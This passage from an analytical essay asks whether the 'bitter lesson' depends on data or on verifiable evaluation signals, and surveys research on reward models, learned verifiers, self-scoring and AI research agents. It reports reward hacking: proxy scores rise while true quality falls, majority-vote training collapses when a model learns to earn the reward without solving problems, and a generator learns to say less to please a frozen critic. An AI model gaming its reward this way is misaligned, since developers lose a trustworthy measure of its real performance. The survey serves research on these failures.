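Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered Sutton's essay within weeks. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 143*, quotes his argument that with enough data, "you do not need to impose a lot of human generated inductive bias". Inductive bias means the assumptions a learner brings to its data. Without enough data, Welling wrote, human knowledge has to supply what is missing.

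He based this on the trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose a physicist has five rough measurements of a falling ball. She will probably predict its path better by assuming constant acceleration than by fitting a flexible curve that bends to match every measurement error. With a million measurements, the curve will no longer follow the errors and may also capture air resistance, which her assumption left out.

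On this view, the advantage of general methods depends on how much data a field has, which could explain why breakthroughs came earlier in some fields than in others. Welling gave self-driving cars as an example of a field without enough data. He thought models there would need stronger assumptions, such as an understanding of physics, and suggested that generative models might supply some of the missing data by producing new examples. Simulators can also supply data, but their accuracy varies by field. The rules of Go are enough to simulate the game perfectly, while the accuracy of a traffic simulator depends on the knowledge of traffic built into it.

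Welling's argument explains the history of language modeling well, since text was plentiful by the time general methods won. But his word "data" covers more than raw examples. The physicist's measurements are useful because they include where the ball was, so a learner can check its prediction against them. Text has the same property, because a model can predict each token from the ones before it and then compare its prediction with the real token.

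Anna Rogers takes the data-centred view further in an ICLR Blogposts essay that describes a loophole in Sutton's argument. His warning against relying on human knowledge covers only the knowledge of the researchers who build the system and doesn't extend to human knowledge in the training data. Language models have little grammar built in, but they train on text that records what people know. Rogers thinks scaling has made the field more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and given researchers less control over it.

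Rogers thinks the analogy with games misled readers. A chess program can generate positions freely, choose which ones to learn from and get equally reliable information from each. But people have to write text, developers must use what exists, and its quality depends on what the writer wanted to achieve. Text also contains a few very common word patterns and an enormous number of rare ones. More text covers the common patterns well but always misses some of the rare ones, and developers don't know which. Sutton himself considers language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson because of a similar worry about human input.

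Her argument about where the knowledge comes from is convincing, but she stretches the word "handcrafted". As with the labelled photographs in Brooks's objection, people can supply examples without being able to state the rules behind them. Most people who write a recipe or a complaint to their landlord don't realize they are supplying examples of grammar. Still, the loophole rules out the stronger claim that computation alone produced language models.

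Rogers argues that synthetic text can't replace human text, because a model can generate more examples of a format, such as summaries or question-and-answer pairs, but can't supply the facts in them. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* notes that Sutton's similar objection is weakest for maths and code, where answers can be checked. A developer can generate a million solutions to such problems and keep the correct ones. Scoring therefore matters more as human text runs short, even if the shortage itself is a data problem.

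### Recorded text as an answer key

A defender of the verifiability reading can reply that the text itself can be used to score predictions. A maths textbook with answers at the back lets a student check thousands of exercises without a teacher. Recorded text likewise supplies the answer to each next-word prediction, because its writers already chose the words. Rogers would call this human knowledge, but human knowledge can also be an evaluation signal, as the labels in an image collection are.

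Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) implemented this idea directly in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They gave a language model a passage of text, hid what followed and asked it to reason before predicting the next token. The model made eight attempts at each position. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its prediction exactly matched the start of the hidden text and ended where a token ended, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then made the successful reasoning more likely. The model could thus earn rewards from ordinary text as it might from maths problems with known answers.

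The text came from 4,428 competition maths problems and their solutions. Many tokens are easy to guess, so Dong and colleagues used a small model to find the uncertain ones and trained mainly on those. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason. Before this training, it correctly predicted 20.4% of the hardest group of test tokens when it answered directly and 1.4% when it reasoned first. After training, it predicted 23.8% correctly when it reasoned first. Accuracy kept improving as training used more computation.

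The model also did better on actual problems. Its score rose from 51.2% to 56.3% on 200 questions with checkable answers, and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A five-point difference on 200 questions could easily be chance, so these results are at best suggestive evidence that better token prediction helped.

This method can use far more computation per recorded token than ordinary pre-training. Each attempt could contain about 8,000 tokens of reasoning, so the model might write 65,000 tokens to learn from one recorded token. If the method works on a larger scale, developers could use more computation to get more out of a limited stock of text, which would ease the limit that the scaling law seems to impose. But Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and didn't test a model without prior training in reasoning. Their results may not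 hold for other kinds of text, because maths solutions are unusually predictable for a reader who can work out the next step, while the next word of a novel may depend mostly on the novelist's taste.

Exact matching is also too strict, because it gives no reward to a model that predicts "hence" when the text has "thus". *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses longer segments, such as whole sentences, and has a trained evaluator judge whether the prediction means the same as the original. This test is closer to what a reader cares about, but it replaces a simple comparison with an evaluator that a model might learn to exploit.

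Researchers don't agree on whether such methods use a verifier. Dong and colleagues call their reward "verifiable", while *RLP* (2025) calls its reward "verifier-free", although it too depends on the recorded text, because it rewards reasoning that makes the actual continuation more likely. Some of the disagreement between the two readings is likewise about what counts as a verifier. Pre-training has no verifier if a verifier has to judge whether an answer is good, but it has more verification than any game-playing program if comparing an answer with a stored one is enough.

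### When improvement carries over

Pre-training rules out the strictest version of the verifiability reading, which holds that general methods need an automatic score for the task people care about. Nobody had such a score for essays, and IBM's researchers had none for translation when they began. Pre-training is still compatible with the weaker claim that a general method needs a scalable score of something, and that improving this score must also make the system better at the task people care about.

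The second half of this claim matters more, because a scalable score of something is almost always available. A model trained to predict a trillion recorded tosses of a fair coin would get an exact score for each prediction with very little computation. But its average loss could never fall below 0.69 nats, and at that level it would have learned only that the coin is fair. The example is an equal problem for the compute-and-data reading, since a trillion tosses is a lot of data. Predicting text well, by contrast, often requires knowledge that is useful elsewhere. For example, working out who committed the crime helps a model predict the last line of a detective story.

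This carry-over can fail badly. Dong and colleagues also trained their starting model further on the same maths text with ordinary next-token loss. Its score on the 200 questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, far too large a drop to be chance, and later reinforcement learning raised it only to 13.0%. A likely reason is that published solutions are short and polished, so the model learned to imitate them and stopped working through problems at length. The text was relevant and the loss measured prediction well, but predicting the text better no longer helped the model solve problems.

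Developers therefore check for carry-over, which brings back the need to score real tasks. Rogers describes a recent practice of selecting training text to optimise a model's results on particular benchmarks. Comparing 50 mixtures of text on 1,000 questions each requires 50,000 scores, far fewer than the trillions in pre-training. Developers can therefore use scores to choose training text even when they can't get enough of them to train on. Rogers sees this selection as a new form of hand-building, in which researchers who once wrote hundreds of patterns now sample hundreds of examples of each.

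The weaker claim also differs from the strict one in its prediction of where general methods should do well. Essays and translations are hard to score, but libraries are full of good ones, so a model can learn a lot by predicting them. Company reorganisations are also hard to score, but companies publish their plans and announcements and rarely a reliable account of whether the change worked. A model trained on those documents could become very good at writing plausible plans without learning which plans succeed.

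## Whether computation can produce the evaluation signal

Developers can train a model to do the scoring, much as Go programs learned their own value functions. This complicates the verifiability reading, which treats a scalable evaluation signal as something a field either has or lacks. If learned scoring works in every field, it is just one more component that general methods take over from people, and a field without a good score today may only need enough computation for a model to learn one.

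This objection is harder to answer than the one from pre-training, because those who raise it accept that search and learning need a good score for the task and deny only that the score has to exist beforehand. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what source of information ties a learned evaluator's scores to the real goal. The source might be people's judgements, a check that a program can run, or only the agreement among a model's own answers.

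### A score learned from comparisons

The best-known learned evaluator is a reward model trained on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a formula published by Bradley and Terry in 1952 turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a version equivalent to

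P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)/s)),

where s sets how noisy people's choices are. When s is 1, a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing.

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. Suppose the model scores A one point above B, but the person chose B. With that gap, the model gave B a 27% probability of being chosen, so its loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training then reduces A's lead.

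A trained reward model meets the first three conditions for a scalable evaluation signal. Whether it meets the fourth, that the score still tracks the real goal under optimisation, depends on how well the model judges answers unlike those that people compared to train it.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a reward model before its scores become misleading. Having people judge every result would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels, and optimised a language model against each proxy. They then used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

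They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. For both, they measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's with the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in the gold score, R:

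- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β determines how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. Both constants differ between the two methods.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at d = 2.5, and at d = 5 the answers would be no better than the original model's. Best-of-n would need about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach the peak and about 200 billion to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from the result of the last one, but it also has to go further to have the same effect.

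In the experiments, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. A developer who could see only the proxy score would have thought the model was still improving. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

Random noise alone would not cause this fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus normally distributed noise with the same variance, half of any apparent gain would be real, so true quality would keep rising. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers that differ from those in the training comparisons. Learned evaluators' preference for long answers can arise this way if the longer answer was always better in those comparisons.

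Using more computation to train larger proxies on the same comparisons led to better answers. Using it to go through the comparisons four times instead of once didn't change the gold score, but training on four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

These were GPT-3-era models. Because the gold model replaced people, the results leave out the mistakes people make when comparing answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. It used GPT-4's verdicts to measure true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

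Fresh comparisons do help. If developers retrain the reward model k times during training, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an additional gain of βd ln k, assuming each round behaves like the first. But people then have to judge new answers in every round, which is the work the reward model was supposed to save them.

### How far a few comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues later proved that, in a simplified model of the problem, the gain in true quality can't exceed

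σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the quality of answers, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. More optimisation raises K, but once K is larger than ln(1 + 2pM), only more comparisons can raise the limit.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the system can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only slowly as n grows, roughly as √(2 ln n).

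In this model, if every answer is relevant (p = 1), 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. A thousand times as much human work raises the limit by only 38%, so a small outside signal can support most of the possible improvement. With no comparisons, the limit is zero, regardless of how much computation the developer uses.

The model assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of all the others. A real reward model can learn, for example, that people prefer answers with clear explanations, and apply this to answers nobody compared. Aouad and colleagues therefore also tested the law on real models, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

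For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, while a straight line explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than the √(ln M) curve when the comparisons were noisy. The returns from extra comparisons clearly diminish, but the exact formula is less certain.

### Making outside judgements go further

Developers can also combine existing evaluators. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) describe a method for this, called Weaver, in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*. In their main test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question, and 33 reward models and language-model judges scored them. Weaver turns the scores into yes-or-no votes and drops evaluators that give nearly every answer the same verdict. It then weights the remaining evaluators by their estimated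 accuracy.

Weaver estimates each evaluator's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Suppose half the answers are right and the evaluators make their mistakes independently. Two evaluators that are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of the answers (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), while an evaluator that guesses at random agrees with each of them only 50% of the time. Weaver can therefore identify the random evaluator without knowing which answers are right.

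However, two evaluators that are each wrong 90% of the time also agree on 82% of the answers, so the rate of agreement doesn't show whether evaluators are mostly right or mostly wrong. Weaver therefore has to assume that most of its evaluators do better than chance.

Across four sets of maths and exam questions, the model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average, its most common answer 72.2%, and the answer Weaver chose 87.7%. A perfect checker would have reached 91.9%, so Weaver closed most of the gap between how often the model can produce a right answer and how often a developer can identify one.

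It did this with correct answers for only about 5 to 10 questions from each set. It used them to estimate how many answers were right and how high a score should count as a yes. In a separate comparison, average accuracy was 79.0% with a standard cut-off, 84.5% with labels for 1% of the questions and 87.5% with labels for 5%, and labelling the rest did not improve it further.

But the evaluation signal depended on more than these few labels. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already used the benchmarks' training questions to exclude reward models that ranked answers no better than chance. The remaining reward models also relied on their own earlier training, which for many included human preferences.

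Weaver performed poorly on a set of competition problems that the model rarely answered correctly. It may also fail if the evaluators share a bias, because their agreement would then look like accuracy. The experiments used it only to choose among finished answers. Training a model to raise Weaver's score would more strongly favor answers that Weaver overrates, and Gao and colleagues' results give reason to expect that Weaver would become less accurate.

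Computation can also reduce the number of outside judgements needed by choosing what to check. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to write short biographies and a second language model, the critic, to find errors in them. For each biography, the critic picks one claim as likely to be false, and an external validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the generator gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0. Both models learn from these rewards, so the critic gets better at finding errors as the generator gets better at avoiding them.

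With eight-sentence biographies and Qwen3-8B, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and used the validator about 439,000 times, compared with 77,000 for RLAC. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes a test that the program might fail, RLAC slightly outperformed a method that ran all the available tests, and used about 192,000 test cases instead of 7.86 million.

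Wu and colleagues then replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones. The smaller Qwen3-4B then got 60.7% of facts correct, compared with 81.7% with real verdicts and 61.9% without training. The two models still competed with each other, but without a reliable source of facts the competition did not improve its accuracy.

Another experiment kept the validator but froze the critic. The share of correct facts was slightly higher, at 82.5%, but the biographies contained an average of only 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6, because the generator had learned to say less. On programming tasks, the frozen critic's tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first, but only 33.9% after the generator had adapted. The method therefore needed both an accurate validator and a critic that kept learning which claims to send it.

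### Judges that learn from other verdicts

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without reasoning about it first. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) train a language model to reason about answers before judging them, using a two-stage method called RLLM. In the first stage, the judge evaluates answers from the model it will later help train, and it receives a reward when its verdict matches a label from a stronger model or a verifier. In the second stage, the judge compares new answers from that model, and its verdicts become the model's rewards.

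Such a judge can also score tasks that have no single right answer. The small model Qwen3-1.7B learned more from a 32-billion-parameter judge than from a conventional reward model or a rule-based checker, on both maths problems and open-ended instructions. But the benchmarks for open-ended instructions also use a language model to decide which answer is better, so the evidence of improvement on those tasks depends on how reliable that model's judgments are.

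Aggarwal and colleagues found that RLLM succeeded only when the judge was substantially more capable than the model it scored and had been trained on that model's answers. Judges trained on other answers gave less accurate guidance. RLLM is therefore a good way to pass on a strong model's judgement to a weaker one, but the most capable model available has no stronger model to judge it.

Another experiment compared three verifiers on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects. These answers are difficult to check because the same answer can be written in many forms. Each verifier checked whether an answer from the model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was equivalent to a reference answer, and the model was trained on the results. The table gives the model's average score on a range of maths and science tests.

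| Verifier used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.3% |
| Hand-written rules (math-verify) | 16.3% |
| Learned verifier (general-verifier) | 9.5% |
| Large language model (GPT-OSS-120B) | 31.8% |

The best result is what we would expect from applying the bitter lesson to evaluation itself, since a large general-purpose model was a far better verifier than rules people wrote for the task. The choice of verifier made little difference on another dataset with simpler answers, where all three verifiers led to scores between 28.7% and 30.5%.

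The result for general-verifier is more worrying, because general-verifier seemed much more accurate than the rules. Aggarwal and colleagues collected 168 answers on which the rules disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, and had people label them. The rules were right in only about 6% of these cases, while general-verifier matched the human labels in 82.7%. Yet training with general-verifier made the model worse, while training with the rules helped a little.

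One possible explanation is that the rules erred mostly by rejecting right answers, whereas general-verifier made the more damaging error of accepting some wrong ones, which the model then learned to produce. Whatever the cause, a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not predict how useful it was for training a model.

### When a model scores itself

All these evaluators still depend on outside information. If computation alone could produce the evaluation signal, a model should be able to score its own answers.

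*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own confidence to choose among its answers. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p ln p, is high when the probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has most of it. Two tokens with probabilities of 50% each give an entropy of 0.69 nats, while 99% and 1% give 0.06. Intrinsic Selection samples up to 128 answers, measures the entropy at each token in the last part of each answer, and chooses the answer with the lowest median entropy.

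Across seven sets of maths, science and programming problems, this method did about as well as choosing the most common answer. It also works when no two answers are the same, which makes voting impossible. On an engineering design task, it did 20% better than a single attempt.

But selection can't help if all the answers are wrong. For problems on which nearly every attempt failed, Giannone and colleagues gave the model hints or experts' marking criteria. This improved its responses to complex clinical questions by up to 26.5%, but it reintroduced outside information.

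Intrinsic Selection needs no labels to choose an answer, but it works only if confident answers are more likely to be right. That connection comes from the model's earlier training. A developer would need some labelled problems to check whether it holds in a new field.

Other researchers have used a model's agreement with itself as a reward. *TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) had a model answer each problem many times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the attempts that gave it. Without labelled answers, this more than doubled a 7-billion-parameter maths model's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American maths competition.

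Suppose a model gives the right answer to one problem 40% of the time and spreads its other attempts over many wrong answers. The right answer gets the most votes, and training makes it more common. On a second problem, the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. That wrong answer gets the most votes, so training makes the model worse at the second problem.

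Zuo and colleagues reported that training with this method took the model beyond its original majority-vote accuracy. This is possible because practice on one problem can improve the model's answers to others. If each problem were separate, the method could only make the model give the answers it already favoured more consistently.

The improvement from training on majority answers may not last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues found that this training at first rivalled training on correct answers. With prolonged training, the model learned to earn the reward without solving the problems, and its accuracy collapsed. The reward measures only agreement among the model's answers, so a model that answered "7" to every problem would get a perfect score. A developer could stop training before the collapse by checking the model's accuracy on some problems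 with known answers. The reward wouldn't show when to stop, because it stays high even as accuracy falls.

### Does the chain always end in an outside signal?

The methods differ both in their anchors and in how much outside checking they need while a system searches or trains.

| Method | What computation contributes | What anchors the verdicts | Outside checks during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Extends past comparisons to new answers | Human choices | None, unless developers retrain it |
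| Weaver | Weighs the votes of many evaluators | A few labelled questions and the evaluators' own training | None |
| RLAC | Chooses which claim or test to check | Wikipedia or test cases | One for each proposed error |
| RLLM | Reasons about answers and compares them | Labels from a stronger model or a verifier | None after the judge's training |
| Intrinsic Selection | Measures the model's confidence | The model's earlier training | None |
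| Majority-answer training | Finds the most common answer | Agreement among samples | None |

When a stronger model supplies the labels, as in RLLM, those labels depend on how that model was trained, which might have involved human comparisons, recorded text or automatic tests. Even majority-answer training starts from a model that learned from human text, which is probably why the model's most common answers are so often right.

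The example of the two panels suggests that this applies beyond current methods. If an expert panel and a panel that gets everything backwards produce the same pattern of agreement, no amount of computation on that pattern can tell them apart. Doing so requires outside information, though in principle very little, since knowing that most of the evaluators do better than chance would be enough.

The amount of labelling needed depends on what the models have already learned. Weaver needed only a few labelled questions because it combined evaluators that had already learned a great deal. Gao and colleagues' proxies had to learn the gold model's preferences and needed about 2,000 comparisons to make much progress. Counting only the labels added at the end would understate how much human judgement these systems use.

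The objection is strongest in mathematics and games, where the outside signal can be just a set of rules, such as those of Go or a formal proof system. People write these rules once, and they stay accurate under optimisation. Elsewhere, the rules cover only part of the goal. Checking a biography against Wikipedia can show that a claim is false, but not that the biography leaves out the most important event in its subject's life.

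The objection therefore refutes the claim that a field must already have a scalable evaluation signal before general methods can work in it. Developers can often build one from a limited number of reliable judgements, and computation lets them use those judgements to score many more attempts. This also gives some support to the compute-and-data reading, because human comparisons are a kind of data.

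But the objection doesn't show that computation alone can score answers, because a learned evaluator needs reliable judgements to begin with. It may need more as the model it scores improves and produces answers unlike those the evaluator learned from. RLAC could keep correcting its critic because looking up a fact took little effort, but correcting a reward model for essays would require people to read the new essays.

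## Progress on tasks that cannot be scored cheaply

A learned evaluator can extend a limited set of human judgements to more cases, but some tasks remain hard to judge because each verdict takes an expert days or because the experts disagree. On the verifiability reading, more computation should help little with these tasks, and systems built on human knowledge should stay competitive. On the compute-and-data reading, general methods should improve on these tasks too, though perhaps later than on others.

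A defender of the bitter lesson can always say that general methods will succeed later. Whether results improve with more computation is therefore better evidence than whether these methods have already succeeded. The verifiability reading also needs evidence about hand-built systems, since they might make no progress on such tasks either.

### What verifier's law predicts

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The prediction doesn't cover tasks that are hard to verify. He also writes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. This implies only that AI will improve more slowly at tasks that are hard to verify, which a supporter of the compute-and-data reading could accept.

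Wei's explanation is mostly about speed. When a machine can check answers quickly, a neural network can take many training steps and learn a lot from each. He thinks this is why progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model proposes programs and an automatic scorer picks out the good ones. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can easily measure any arrangement, but nobody has an example of one better than the best known. This is close to having a field with very few examples but easily scored answers, which would separate the effect of scoring from that of data. It favours the verifiability reading, although the language model had already learned from a lot of text.

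In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that in the 1980s the best way to predict whether a computer would take over a job was to ask whether someone could write out the steps. Now, he writes, it is to ask whether a machine can check the result, because an AI system can then practise the task. On tasks without such a check, AI systems have to improve through generalisation from other training, which he describes as "fingers crossed", or through imitation, which he considers weaker. He thinks this explains why language models have improved faster at maths and code than at creative and strategic work.

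Like Wei's post, Karpathy's is about AI progress in general and doesn't mention the bitter lesson. He contrasts learned programs with handwritten ones and expects the handwritten ones to do well where people can specify the steps. Tasks whose results are hard to check don't always meet that condition. Nobody can write out the steps for raising morale in an office or quickly check whether it has risen, so his account gives neither approach an advantage there.

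Even *The bitter lesson boundary is a gradient, not a binary*, which connects the lesson with checking, suggests using learned components where checks are weak and turning a system's behaviour into fixed rules where exact checks exist, though it offers this as a conjecture. The verifiability reading would lead us to expect nearly the opposite, with hand-built rules for tasks that are hard to check.

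### What carries over from maths

Researchers can test Karpathy's idea of generalisation by training a model only on tasks with checkable answers and measuring whether it gets better at tasks without them.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined over 20 open models that did well at maths and found that most had not improved at other tasks. The training method predicted which ones had. To test this, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems in two ways. Some versions imitated a larger model's correct solutions, while another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each right answer.

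They then gave the models four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. The starting model averaged 45.7%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53.2%, while imitation lowered it to 29.0% or 21.1%, depending on whether the larger model had reasoned at length in its solutions. Reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did, and mostly for words like "but" and "so". This may be why it did less damage to other skills.

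More than half of the gain came from the conversation test, where the starting model scored 10% and the trained model scored 28.2%. Some of that improvement could reflect better formatting of answers rather than better understanding.

More recent results are mixed. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same maths training changed Qwen3's and Google's Gemma-3's scores in opposite directions on many other tasks, so improvement in maths did not reliably predict improvement elsewhere. Transfer between similar tasks seems more reliable. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks raised a model's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest gain was on projects that take hours, which the training tasks did not include, but it came from solving five of 20 projects instead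 of one.

All of these tests used a program or an answer key for scoring. They show that progress on one checkable task can carry over to another, but the disagreement between the readings is about tasks without such checks.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. The prompts were maths problems, questions from many subjects (mostly scientific), or open-ended requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model. Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended conversation, measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to one from an early version of GPT-4. MATH500 is a set of maths problems.

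| Training | Arena-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 71.6% |
| Imitating recorded conversations | 12.6% | 46.2% |
| Maths problems, verifier | 64.2% | 79.8% |
| Maths problems, reward model | 65.8% | 78.8% |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 65.9% | 77.6% |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 73.7% | 78.6% |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.4% | 79.2% |

Training on maths problems with a verifier improved conversation about 70% as much as training on open-ended requests did. Part of this large carry-over may have been easy to get, because the starting model had no training as a chat assistant and practice at answering any kind of question could have taught it to respond properly. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) instead compared maths-trained models with ordinary chat models, and found that the maths-trained ones were worse at tasks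 such as writing emails and outlining essays.

The gains from verifiable questions also levelled off. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, reached only 65.0% on Arena-Hard. This supports the verifiability reading, because more data and computation of this kind did not make up for the missing evaluation signal.

The reward model also helped little on its own. On maths problems, using it instead of the verifier added only 1.6 points. The large gains came when it scored answers to more open-ended prompts. Yin and colleagues had separated suitable prompts from a way to score the answers, which Sutton's examples always supplied together, and found that conversation improved most with both.

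The main weakness of this experiment is that a language model, not a person, judged the conversations, and its judgments may share some biases with the reward model. Training on open-ended requests was still 14 points ahead of training on maths with a verifier in a version of the test that discounts length and formatting, so those do not explain the lead.

### Research with few tests

Machine-learning research is an intermediate case. A computer can measure whether a new training method works, but each measurement may require training a model. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) opens by quoting Sutton's wish in "The Bitter Lesson" for AI agents that "can discover like we can". In each of its 140 tasks, an agent tries to improve one part of a machine-learning system, such as the optimiser or the loss, and the benchmark tests the result in several settings.

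On each measure, the worst of several human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Because different human methods are best on different measures, the best human results average 42.6. Agents could see the code for these methods and run up to three tests before submitting. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the five models on the full benchmark, averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 at the end. It beat the human methods in robotics and optimisation, but not in the other ten areas.

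Lyu and colleagues also tried giving agents more computation. Sampling many proposals or allowing more rounds of experiments often improved the best score on simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder task, the agents still scored below the best human method. Two other approaches, an evolutionary search and further training of the model, used results from only two of the three test settings. Scores in those two held steady or rose, while scores in the hidden setting fell. Gao and colleagues had found the same problem with reward models.

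Another experiment imitated a researcher with limited computation. On five tasks about pre-training language models, the usual rules allow three tests on a model with 345 million parameters. Lyu and colleagues let the agent divide the computation for two of those tests as it liked, across up to 20 tests and on models as small as 51 million parameters. With the same amount of text per run, that computation would be enough for about 13 runs of the smallest model.

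Most agents did worse with this freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 spent heavily and still did worse. A small model is quick to test, but a method that helps it may not help a large one. The agents therefore had to decide which small-model results to trust, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked the scientific judgement to do so.

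These results fit the prediction that computation helps less when informative tests take a lot of resources. They don't show that people have found a way around this problem, because the human methods are the best that many researchers produced over years, whereas an agent had only a few tests. Newer models may also do better.

The benchmark results also do not show that hand-built knowledge stays competitive. The human methods are mostly general learning procedures, such as optimisers, rather than rules about a particular domain. People who invent better ones are following Sutton's advice, so the benchmark compares people and AI systems as inventors of general methods.

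### When the judges are experts

Judging a whole research paper is even harder. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model and extra money for experiments. Members of the original papers' research teams then reviewed the results.

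The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty computing environments and compiling complete papers. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

Verifier's law would predict this contrast. A program that crashes gives an agent feedback within minutes, whereas a poor research question may not look poor until the paper is finished. A shortage of data would also produce it. Published papers contain plenty of code and results but rarely record how the researchers decided to abandon an idea, so a model has few examples of such decisions to learn from.

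Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Lack of computation was therefore not the immediate problem, and a larger budget would not have helped, because the agents had already stopped looking for better ideas.

The agents did have access to AI reviewers. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable judge of research could produce quick progress through reinforcement learning, but they can't tell whether this tool recognised quality or would have rejected any paper, because both papers were bad.

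Human reviewers aren't a very reliable standard either. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. This noise matters less for the two papers here, which the reviewers found unambiguously poor, but it would matter a great deal to anyone training a model on such decisions.

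Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they got similar results.

### Persuasion as a counterexample

Changing someone's mind about politics seems at least as open-ended as writing a paper, yet AI already does it better than experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations, most about British policy. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader.

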